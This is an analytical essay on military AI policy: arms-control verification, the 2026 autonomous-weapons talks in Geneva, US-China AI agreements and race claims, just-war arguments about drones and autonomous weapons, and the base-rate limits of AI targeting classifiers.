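Countries' willingness to limit valuable weapons has depended on being able to check that their rivals are doing the same. The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, once each could count the other's silos from space. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes one difficulty in verifying the 1987 treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked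 the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off.

States also refuse limits that would preserve a rival's lead. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The same study finds that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else.

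### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which they added the laser ban. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the United Nations for negotiations on rules for such weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

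The convention's 128 members met in Geneva the following month to decide whether to start negotiating. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States wanted governments to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines instead, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Because the convention works by consensus, any member could block a decision.

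Løvold (2026), who works for a group that wants a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text became weaker during the last night. The majority had first proposed to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To try to win over Russia and the United States, it accepted an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts, and then one whose legal force states would settle later. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. At about half past three in the morning, "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions were removed.

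Governments will therefore spend two more years on the subject without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to A News. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that a binding agreement is still possible. But the members would again have to adopt it by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it.

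Reports disagree about whether France and Germany supported binding rules. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for such rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a report in the Guardian, says that France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey all resisted a binding law. It also says that China was willing to support a new protocol.

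If that is right, China, the rival American advocates cite most often, was more willing to accept rules than the US government was. But China risked little by saying so when Russia was certain to object. China has also defined unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly, describing them in a 2022 paper for the convention as ones that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban would constrain hardly anyone.

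The outcome in Geneva does not show whether the military powers refuse binding rules because each hopes to gain from the weapons, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or because none trusts the others to comply, as in a stag hunt. The military value of autonomy suggests that they have both motives. A drone that can find its own target is still useful after the enemy has jammed its radio link, so an army at war won't give up such drones as easily as armies gave up blinding lasers.

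Supporters of a treaty could write one outside the convention, without the military powers, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Most states joined that treaty, but Russia, China and the United States did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. A ban can change the behaviour of states that have not joined by making a weapon disreputable, but members that border a hostile non-member have the strongest reason to leave.

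### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have also discussed military AI directly. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel between their governments on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

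Bessent gave two quite different descriptions of the agreement in one CNBC interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, that would rule out fully autonomous weapons. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Almost every army already meets that standard, because a general orders the operation. After that order, a drone swarm could choose all its own targets without breaking the agreement.

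The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

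Both governments are still competing. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. In September, Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after the summit but added that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI). Bessent saw no conflict, because he regards the race to build the best AI and the rules for its use in war as separate matters. Two states can indeed compete to build better models while both preferring that no model can start a war. But the agreement's wording is so loose that it gives little evidence of how either state would behave if restraint meant giving up an advantage.

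### Whether China is racing

Some American officials and executives believe that China is trying to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt it. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of its promoters work in the technology industry, which benefits if the government is afraid of falling behind.

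The Chinese government's published plans also emphasize using AI throughout the economy more than building superintelligence. That fits Ding's theory that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology widely. Hatz found that scholars tend not to call the AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though the competition could include a race in military applications.

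There is some evidence on the other side. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, named superintelligence as an ultimate goal. CSET's study of military contracts shows that the Chinese armed forces want AI from private firms and universities as well as state arms makers. Neither amounts to a government programme to build superintelligence. But the lack of a visible programme is not strong evidence that none exists, since the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat stayed hidden for more than a decade.

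A race to superintelligence would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory because it needs enormous data centres. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Bessent also thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times.

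The comparison covers only two sites, not all the computing power available to each country. Chinese companies also rent computing power in foreign data centres, which is why the Commerce Department's November rules covered such rentals, and they can save computing power by training on the answers of American models. Still, given these figures, China is unlikely to be able to win a race soon if it depends mainly on computing power. The figures are weaker evidence of what China would do with more chips.

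A Chinese disadvantage in computing power also makes restraint less risky for the United States. If China is a year behind, a three-month American pause would use up a quarter of the lead and still leave the United States ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety. One model in Hatz's review gives his argument some support, because races in that model are especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not start a preventive war before the United States won. They also doubt that the current American government would use its lead to work on safety, and they warn that a race could end with nobody in control of the AI.

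China will almost certainly keep developing AI whatever the United States does, because AI is useful to its economy and its army. It is much less clear that China would start a crash programme to build superintelligence if the United States did not. Rendall and colleagues argue that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the Americans are racing. They cited the repeated loosening of controls on chip exports as evidence of American moderation, but that evidence has weakened because Washington tightened the controls a month later.

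### Checking software

Even a government that wants restraint needs a way to check whether its rival is complying, and software is harder to inspect than missiles. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. No comparable test shows in advance whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Researchers study what happens inside these systems, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

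Limits on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify because the same drone may need an operator's permission to attack or choose its own targets, depending on its software. Its owner could install different software after an inspection. The owner would also be reluctant to show anyone the code, because an enemy who knew how the drone recognised targets could learn to deceive it.

One response is to check how armies use their weapons. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of every attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. An international body would hold a digital fingerprint of each record, so that nobody could alter the record without detection. Investigators could ask to see the record after a suspicious attack. The records would not show whether a drone could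 attack on its own, and a state might refuse to hand them over during a war. But they would make routine cheating riskier, since any investigated attack could expose it.

For the most advanced models, many proposals focus on chips, which only a few factories can make. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would check the snapshots from a sample of chips against the training the owner had declared. If inspectors also knew who owned the chips, a state would find it hard to train a very large model in secret.

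Such a system would work less well over time. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence with widely available hardware, and inspectors can't track every ordinary computer. Limits on chips also face the difficulty that defeated the Baruch Plan. If Epoch AI's figures are a fair guide, freezing computing power at today's levels would preserve a large American lead, and China would have little reason to accept it. An equal ceiling for both countries would be fairer, but the United States would have to give up more to meet it.

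Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for limits on AI. They point to the smaller steps Cold War governments took to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely, such as exchanging information about their forces. These steps don't require either side to give up a weapon, so there is less to verify. In a stag hunt, such steps can still give each side more reason to expect restraint from the other. The safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September could serve this purpose if officials use it to report accidents and explain unusual military activity.

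Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail. If both rivals know how to control an advanced system, it matters less which of them builds one first. However, Hatz describes Ding's study of how the United States shared nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that complex methods were harder to share than simple ones. They required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets about its own weapons.

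## Whether soldiers and civilians are owed the best tools

A state that cannot deter every attack or persuade its rivals to hold back may have to send soldiers to fight. The protection premise is that the state owes these soldiers, and civilians, the safest means of defence it can provide. This is a moral claim, so figures on past wars can't settle it. The people it covers have different claims on the state. The state orders its own soldiers into danger and taxes its own civilians in return for defending them, but civilians near the fighting may be citizens of the enemy state.

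### Strawser's argument

The best-known philosophical case for a duty to protect soldiers through technology is about drones. The American philosopher Bradley Strawser made it in *Moral Predators* (2010). He served eight years in the Air Force, according to UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*. His argument has four steps.

1. It is wrong to order someone to run a potentially lethal risk that the good aim of the order does not require.
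2. A remotely piloted aircraft removes the risk to the pilot.
3. It can often do the job of a manned aircraft without any loss in the ability to fight justly.
4. So, other things equal, a state that is fighting justly must use it instead of a manned aircraft.

Strawser calls the first step the principle of unnecessary risk. Jenkins, in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, compares a commander who ignores it to a police department that sends a person to defuse a bomb when it has a robot. Even critics of armed robots accept this principle. Sharkey (2012), in *Killing Made Easy*, counts at least 6,000 ground robots in the wars of the Middle East, up from 150 in 2004, and grants that they have saved many soldiers' lives, mainly by dealing with roadside bombs.

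*Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) quotes the principle in full, including its conditions that the safer means must not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse. If a drone's camera were worse than a pilot's eyes at telling a rifle from a shovel, the duty to use the drone would no longer apply, however many pilots it saved. The principle also requires the safest adequate tool, which need not be the most capable one. If an old drone and a new one both keep the pilot at home and do the job equally well, Strawser's argument gives no reason to buy the new one.

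Strawser's other condition is a just cause, so his principle applies only to orders with a good aim. Palantir, by contrast, would give the Marine the better rifle whether or not the war is right. In a war of aggression, the way to spare soldiers unnecessary risk is to bring them home.

A defender of Palantir's view could reply that soldiers rarely choose their wars and suffer just as much in bad ones. That is a good argument for body armour and field hospitals, but a weaker one for a better missile, which would also help the wrong side to win. In practice, protective equipment and weapons are hard to separate, since a rifle both protects its owner and kills other people.

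In 2012 Strawser argued that people who object to American targeted killings should object to the policy, not the drones. The Foreign Policy Association's *The Morality and Effectiveness of US Drone Policy* replied that the abstract question about drones does not matter apart from the policy. That goes too far, because an army in a just war still has to choose its aircraft. But a government buys aircraft years before it knows which wars it will fight, so the purchase depends on a guess about how it and its successors will behave.

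### What the law requires

The nearest legal counterpart is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing their means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. This duty is separate from the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose an unguided bomb dropped on an ammunition depot would kill five civilians and a guided bomb would kill one. Even if the depot is so important that five deaths would not be excessive, a commander who can just as easily use the guided bomb must do so.

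Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether international law would forbid the use of any new weapon they develop or acquire. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its armed forces also review new weapons. Lawyers can use these reviews to stop an unlawful weapon, but not to make a government buy a better one. Frequent software updates complicate the reviews. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, lawyers would repeatedly have to decide whether a new AI model differs enough from the last to need another review.

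Gross (2016), in *The New Way of War*, asks whether these rules create a duty to use drones. He finds no treaty that imposes one and too little consistent practice among states to establish a customary rule. However, he thinks the duty follows from the general principles of the law of armed conflict, above all the duty of precaution. A drone can watch a target for hours, its crew can wait until civilians have left, and military lawyers can study the pictures before anyone fires. If that makes it the least harmful weapon available, a commander should choose it.

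Unlike Strawser's duty, this one applies to both sides, whichever is in the right. It also depends on circumstances. Gross notes that precision is unnecessary against troops in an empty desert, and that in a dusty city an unguided cannon on a helicopter may be more accurate than a laser-guided missile.

Gross's evidence that drones spare civilians is mixed. Three groups that tracked American strikes in Pakistan estimated that civilians made up between 5.7 and 25.7 per cent of the dead, and only about 2 to 3 per cent in 2012 and 2013. Gross contrasts this with an estimate that about half the people killed by past wars were civilians. The comparison is skewed in the drone's favour, because that estimate covers whole wars fought by every means, while the drone strikes were attacks on selected people. Van der Linden (2016), in *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, infers from the fall in civilian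 deaths that the Americans were not taking enough care at first. If so, civilian deaths depended on how carefully people used the drones as well as on how accurate the drones were.

A duty to acquire a weapon goes further than a duty to use one already owned. Gross believes that the duty to use would extend to acquisition, but he leaves the limits open. He asks whether a rich country may decline to buy drones because it objects to them or wants to spend the money on something else, and whether countries with drones would have to share them with countries that lack them. He also sees a perverse incentive not to buy precise weapons, since a state without them cannot break a duty to use them.

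Article 57 is addressed to people planning an attack, and what is feasible for them depends on the weapons they already have. It does not by itself require a finance ministry to buy better ones when it draws up a budget. The ministry also has to compare drones with other ways to save lives, such as air-raid shelters, which may protect more people in a small country. A duty to acquire better weapons would therefore have to come from a broader duty to protect people, and that duty doesn't single out any one technology.

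### Sharing risk between soldiers and civilians

Ways of fighting that are safer for soldiers can be more dangerous for civilians. The sociologist Martin Shaw calls this "risk transfer". Olsthoorn gives the example of the Kosovo war of 1999, in which NATO lost nobody in combat and about 500 civilians died. The military ethicist Martin Cook observed that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews.

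Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, offer a test for when such a change is fair. They ask readers to imagine 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is 40. The government can choose among several policies, the first two of which come from the philosopher James Lenman. The names in the table are descriptive labels.

| Policy | Each person's risk | Expected deaths |
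|---|---|---|
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrificing a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| Larger equal reduction | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Sacrificing a minority saves more lives than the equal reduction, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, for other people's benefit. Simpson and Müller consider that unfair. The unequal reduction differs because it makes everybody safer, though some gain more. Simpson and Müller would prefer the larger equal reduction, but robots cannot provide it, since they remove the risk to one side's soldiers and leave some risk to the other side's civilians.

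They conclude that robots must meet two conditions. Civilians must face less risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human army, and the remaining risk must be as low as technologically feasible. These conditions also apply to remotely piloted drones. A weapon that meets them is like a dam that protects a valley from floods. The dam creates a new danger because it might burst, but the villagers are better off as long as their overall risk of drowning falls.

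The requirement to make the risk to civilians as low as feasible comes close to a duty to use the best tools. But "best" here means safest for civilians, which may conflict with what an army wants. For example, a slower targeting system with more checks could protect civilians better but be less effective in battle.

Some writers reject the condition that civilians must not become less safe. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state should give its own soldiers priority over civilians who are not under its control. A state has special duties to its soldiers, many of whom may be conscripts. Those duties are a reason to spend money or accept delay on the soldiers' behalf, but it is harder to see why they would justify putting a foreign child who threatens nobody at greater risk.

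Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is a standard work, goes further in the civilians' favour and wants soldiers to accept some risk to themselves to spare civilians. Olsthoorn replies that this makes sense only if the risk helps somebody. Sending a manned bomber in low might show good faith, but if a drone would kill fewer civilians, using the bomber would expose both the crew and the civilians to extra risk just to prove the crew's valour.

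The case for drones depends largely on what they replace. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, whom Hall discusses in *Just War Contra Drone Warfare*, thinks advocates wrongly compare drones with mass bombing instead of with other ways of killing one particular person. A drone's Hellfire missile kills within about 15 metres and a grenade within about 3, so the missile's lethal area is about 25 times as large. But a soldier has to get close to use a grenade.

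### Whether safe force invites more wars

Simpson and Müller's test compares two ways of carrying out the same operations. But if safer weapons lead a government to fight a war it would otherwise have avoided, the effect on civilians should be compared with peace. Suppose an air force flies 10 raids that kill two civilians each. If new drones halve the deaths per raid but the government now orders 30 raids, civilian deaths rise from 20 to 30.

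Politicians have openly valued this effect. According to The Brooklyn Rail (2016), Senator John Warner was behind a requirement in 2000 that a third of the Pentagon's armed aircraft be unmanned by 2010, because he thought the public would no longer tolerate wars with many American casualties. Van der Linden adds that President Barack Obama could announce the 2011 intervention in Libya without asking Congress, partly because it needed no ground troops.

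Fearon's bargaining model shows how the danger could arise even between careful governments. Suppose the stronger state in the earlier example, with its 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, acquires safer weapons that cut its cost of war from 10 to 2. War is then worth 58 to it instead of 50, so it demands more. Talks now fail if the weaker state believes its own chance of winning is above 52 per cent, rather than above 60 per cent as before, so a smaller mistake is enough to start a war.

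The blog post *The Morality of Killing* (2012) quotes Strawser's reply that nobody can predict such effects well enough to justify deliberately exposing soldiers to needless danger. Jenkins adds that some wars ought to be easier to start. If drones had made it politically possible to stop the Rwandan genocide in 1994, the lower threshold for war would have been a benefit. Safer forces could also make a promise to defend an ally more believable, since fewer soldiers would die keeping it.

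Strawser's reply is convincing for a commander whose country is already at war, because withholding a drone from a pilot would not undo the decision to fight. It is less convincing for a legislature deciding what to buy, because part of its job is to predict how future governments will use their forces. David Cortright, a scholar of peace studies, wrote in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012) that he did not object to keeping troops safe, but worried that people who admire a weapon's effectiveness would stop asking whether its missions are right.

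The record in Pakistan only partly supports the worry. By the count Gross uses, American drone strikes rose from 10 in the four years to 2007 to 122 in 2010, then fell to 27 in 2013, although drones had not become scarcer or more dangerous to use. Politics can therefore limit the use of a low-risk weapon as well as encourage it. Walzer, as summarised in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Ethics, Technology & War*, found that the Obama administration had relaxed the rules for targeted killing without public debate. A legislature could address that by requiring the same vote for a drone campaign as for sending troops.

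### Killing without being at risk

The legal scholar Paul Kahn argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that soldiers may kill each other only because each side endangers the other, which makes killing an enemy, in a sense, self-defence. Kahn concluded that a side that faces no danger loses this justification, and its use of force must become a kind of policing, with stricter rules about whom it may harm.

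The usual answer is that people may also defend others. The philosopher Seth Lazar explains in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* that, on Walzer's account, people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten other people's lives. An invading tank crew cannot hurt a drone pilot on the far side of the country, but it can hurt the infantry and villagers in front of it, so the pilot may fire to defend them. Drones are not unusual in this respect, since artillery crews have long killed people who could not hit back.

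Kahn's argument is stronger when the targets threaten hardly anyone. A man in a remote village who may be planning something is more like a criminal suspect than an invading soldier, and a government that can watch him for weeks at no risk has less excuse for acting on weak evidence. In 2013 the White House adopted standards close to those of policing, which allowed strikes away from war zones only if capture was not feasible and officials were nearly certain that no civilian would be hurt. Van der Linden judges that the administration mostly ignored these standards.

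Drone crews often watch their targets for days and then see the results of the strike, and some develop post-traumatic stress. This counts against another concern, that people who run no risk will become careless about killing. Rebera and Wood (2025) think the conduct of Ukraine's drone pilots shows that the traditional soldierly virtues still matter. Olsthoorn thinks restraint is more essential to a soldier than courage, and a person can show restraint from any distance.

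### Leaving the decision to a machine

Strawser defended drones with human pilots and rejected weapons that would choose their own targets, because he thought a responsible person must make the decision to kill. His argument therefore doesn't extend automatically to the fully autonomous weapons that governments have been discussing in Geneva, even though such weapons could keep more soldiers out of danger.

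The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the standard argument against autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its designers built it to learn and could not foresee what it would do, the commander did not order the crime, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that if nobody is responsible for such a killing, armies must not use weapons likely to cause it.

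Simpson and Müller reply that the people who deploy an autonomous weapon are responsible. Adults who give rifles to children cannot excuse themselves by saying that the children made their own choices. They also compare autonomous weapons to bridges. Public officials set a standard for the bridge, engineers build to it, and drivers obey the weight limit. If a bridge that met a reasonable standard collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Similarly, nobody may be to blame if a robot that meets a proper standard kills a civilian, though its owner might still owe compensation.

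This answers Sparrow only if somebody sets the standard and tests the robot against it, which is why Simpson and Müller want governments to regulate. They expect autonomous weapons to meet the standard most easily where there are few civilians, as in air combat or under water. Unlike a river, an enemy can deliberately change the conditions by disguising vehicles or hiding among civilians, so a weapon that passed its tests might fail in the field.

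Other critics think it is disrespectful to let a machine kill a person, however accurate the machine is. Simpson and Müller expect this feeling to fade as robots become familiar, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. But people can get used to things that are wrong, so this prediction does not settle whether the objection is sound. Their comparison with artillery is a better reply, because killing someone with a shell fired over a hill is no more personally respectful than killing them with a robot, and few people think artillery is wrong for that reason.

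### Three cases

Suppose an army has a new bomb that is more accurate than its old one and just as easy to use. An attack on an enemy headquarters in a city would probably kill eight civilians with the old bomb and two with the new one. Article 57 requires the army to use the new bomb. If it has only 10 of them and 30 targets, it should use them where they would spare the most civilians. But if eight deaths would have been excessive and two are not, the new bomb allows the army to lawfully carry out an attack it would otherwise have had to cancel. Gross warns of this effect. The attack may still be right, but its defenders can't say that the new bomb saved six lives, because without it nobody in that neighbourhood would have died.

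Suppose a government wants to kill a militia leader in a neighbouring country, and there is a 40 per cent chance that its informant has identified the wrong man. Three soldiers would probably die in a commando raid, and parliament would refuse to approve one. A drone strike would risk no soldiers and need no vote. Strawser's principle would favour the drone only if the government had a good aim and would otherwise send the commandos. Here it would otherwise do nothing, so the drone saves no soldiers. The government would have to justify the strike by the threat the man poses, the quality of the evidence and the danger to bystanders. On these facts it should probably wait for better evidence.

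The hardest case is an AI targeting aid that helps soldiers find attackers quickly but more often mistakes civilians for fighters. Over 100 operations, 10 soldiers and 10 civilians would die without it, and 4 soldiers and 14 civilians would die with it. Total deaths fall from 20 to 18, so someone who only counts lives would use it, as would someone who gives soldiers priority. Simpson and Müller's test forbids it because it makes civilians less safe for the soldiers' benefit. The law is less clear, since commanders may consider their own troops' safety when they judge which precautions are feasible.

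The army may have an option besides using the aid as it is or giving it up. Suppose a second person checks each target before anyone fires, and the check prevents six of the civilian deaths but the delay leads to one more soldier's death. Five soldiers and eight civilians would then die, fewer of each than without the aid. An army can find such an arrangement only if it has measured how often the aid is wrong and whom it is wrong about.

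## Whether the most capable tool is the best one to field

A weapon can be the best in at least four senses. It can do the most in good conditions, fail the least often, give the most help to the soldiers who use it, or achieve the most for its price. The best-tool premise is that a state should field the most capable tool, which is the best only in the first sense. But soldiers also need a weapon to work in bad weather, and the finance ministry has to be able to afford to replace it.

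The American Excalibur artillery shell shows that a weapon can become far less effective in combat while still performing just as well on a test range. It steers by satellite navigation, can land within a few metres of a target about 40 kilometres away, and costs roughly $100,000. In 2024 Daniel Patt, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Congress that about 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later only 6 per cent did, because the Russians had adapted their jamming.

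Much of the public evidence on military AI is about speed. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, notes that military leaders credit Project Maven with greatly reducing the time it takes to find and strike targets, but that many claims about how well such technology works remain untested. An army can easily time its planners, but it takes much longer to find out whether they chose the right targets.

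### Skill, numbers and price in Ukraine

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the results of land battles depend less on weapons than on how armies use them. Since 1918, competent armies have survived heavy fire by spreading out, hiding, and moving while their own guns suppress the enemy's. Defenders have also kept reserves well behind the front. Better weapons do enormous damage to an army that neglects these methods and much less to one that has mastered them. A government that pays for new weapons by cutting training may therefore weaken its army.

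Biddle applied the argument to Ukraine in a 2023 article, *Back in the Trenches*. Ukrainian forces broke through thin Russian lines near Kharkiv in September 2022. The following summer they failed to break through in the south, where the Russians had dug deep defences behind minefields. Ukraine had received modern Western tanks by then, so better equipment cannot explain the earlier attack's success.

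Drones have since become the main cause of death in the war, but this does not necessarily count against Biddle. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Many of these drones are cheap models that a pilot steers through a video headset, and Watling and Reynolds also found that 60 to 80 per cent of those failed to reach their targets. Ukraine can accept that failure rate because it makes millions of drones.

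A drone of this kind costs about $500. If 30 per cent reach their targets, each hit costs about $1,700. An Excalibur hit costs about $143,000 at a 70 per cent success rate and about $1.7 million at 6 per cent. The comparison favours the drone somewhat, because it leaves out the pilot's time and the drone's shorter range and smaller charge. Destroying a tank can take several drones, but even ten drone hits would cost much less than one Excalibur hit.

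Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew these drones in a Ukrainian unit, wrote in 2025 that 43 per cent of his team's flights hit their targets, or 20 to 30 per cent if he counted missions the team had to call off. In most of the successful missions, another weapon had already hit the target. He thought a mortar shell, at under $100, could often have done the same job. His figures come from one team, but they fit Biddle's view that a weapon's value depends on what an army combines it with.

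Some jobs do require the most advanced system. Ukraine has relied on American Patriot batteries to stop Russian ballistic missiles, which no $500 drone can do, even though each interceptor costs several million dollars. The war is also limited evidence about other theatres, since a navy fighting across an ocean could make little use of a drone that flies 20 kilometres.

Ukrainian manufacturers choose how much AI to use on similarly practical grounds. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center makes semi-autonomous drones, said in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the enemy camouflages them. He considers it effective in large offensives, when targets are in the open. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporters leaves the final decision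 to strike to a human operator, although Matviyuk wants to keep reducing the operator's other work. Both armies also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them, which is simpler than making the drones autonomous.

### When 99 per cent accuracy is not enough

Suppose an army uses an AI classifier to look for combatants among 100,000 people in a city, of whom 1,000 are combatants. The classifier correctly identifies 99 per cent of combatants and 99 per cent of civilians. It therefore flags 990 combatants, but it also flags 1 per cent of the 99,000 civilians, which is another 990 people, so half the people it flags are civilians.

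This happens because civilians outnumber combatants by 99 to 1. The odds that a flagged person is a combatant are the odds before the scan multiplied by how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a combatant than a civilian. Here that is 1/99 × 99, or even odds. If half the 100,000 people were combatants, the same classifier would flag 49,500 combatants and 500 civilians, and 99 per cent of the list would be correct. So a classifier that did well in a test with equal numbers of combatants and civilians could still produce a list that is half civilians when used in a city.

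To be 95 per cent sure that a flagged person is a combatant, an officer needs odds of 19 to 1. If the odds are even after the flag, any further evidence must be 19 times as likely to turn up for a combatant as for a civilian. A recording of the person planning an ambush might meet that standard. A second look at the same picture often will not, because a shovel that looks like a rifle to the classifier may look like one to an analyst too.

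Human reviewers also make mistakes. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites, human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time. Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, though it has probably improved since then. Suppose that reviewers were right 84 per cent of the time about each group in the example, and that their mistakes were independent of the classifier's. They would approve 832 of the flagged combatants and 158 of the flagged civilians, so about one person in six on the final list would still be a civilian. If they approved half the flags without looking and checked the rest, 574 civilians would stay on the list. Checking all 1,980 flags, at ten minutes each, would take 330 hours.

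Reviewers could concentrate on the doubtful cases if the classifier's confidence scores were reliable. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson blamed its training data. An enemy can also create conditions that the training data did not cover. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a test in which eight US Marines got past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some did somersaults, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree.

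### Whether people overrule the machine

Human review protects civilians only if reviewers are willing to reject a machine's advice when it is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people follow such advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

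In most rounds, the participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an AI system or a human analyst, and whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still in training.

Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Among those who received AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with moderate knowledge, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. Skill at the task mattered too. With AI advice, people who had failed every practice round switched more than a quarter of the time, while those with perfect scores switched 18 per cent of the time.

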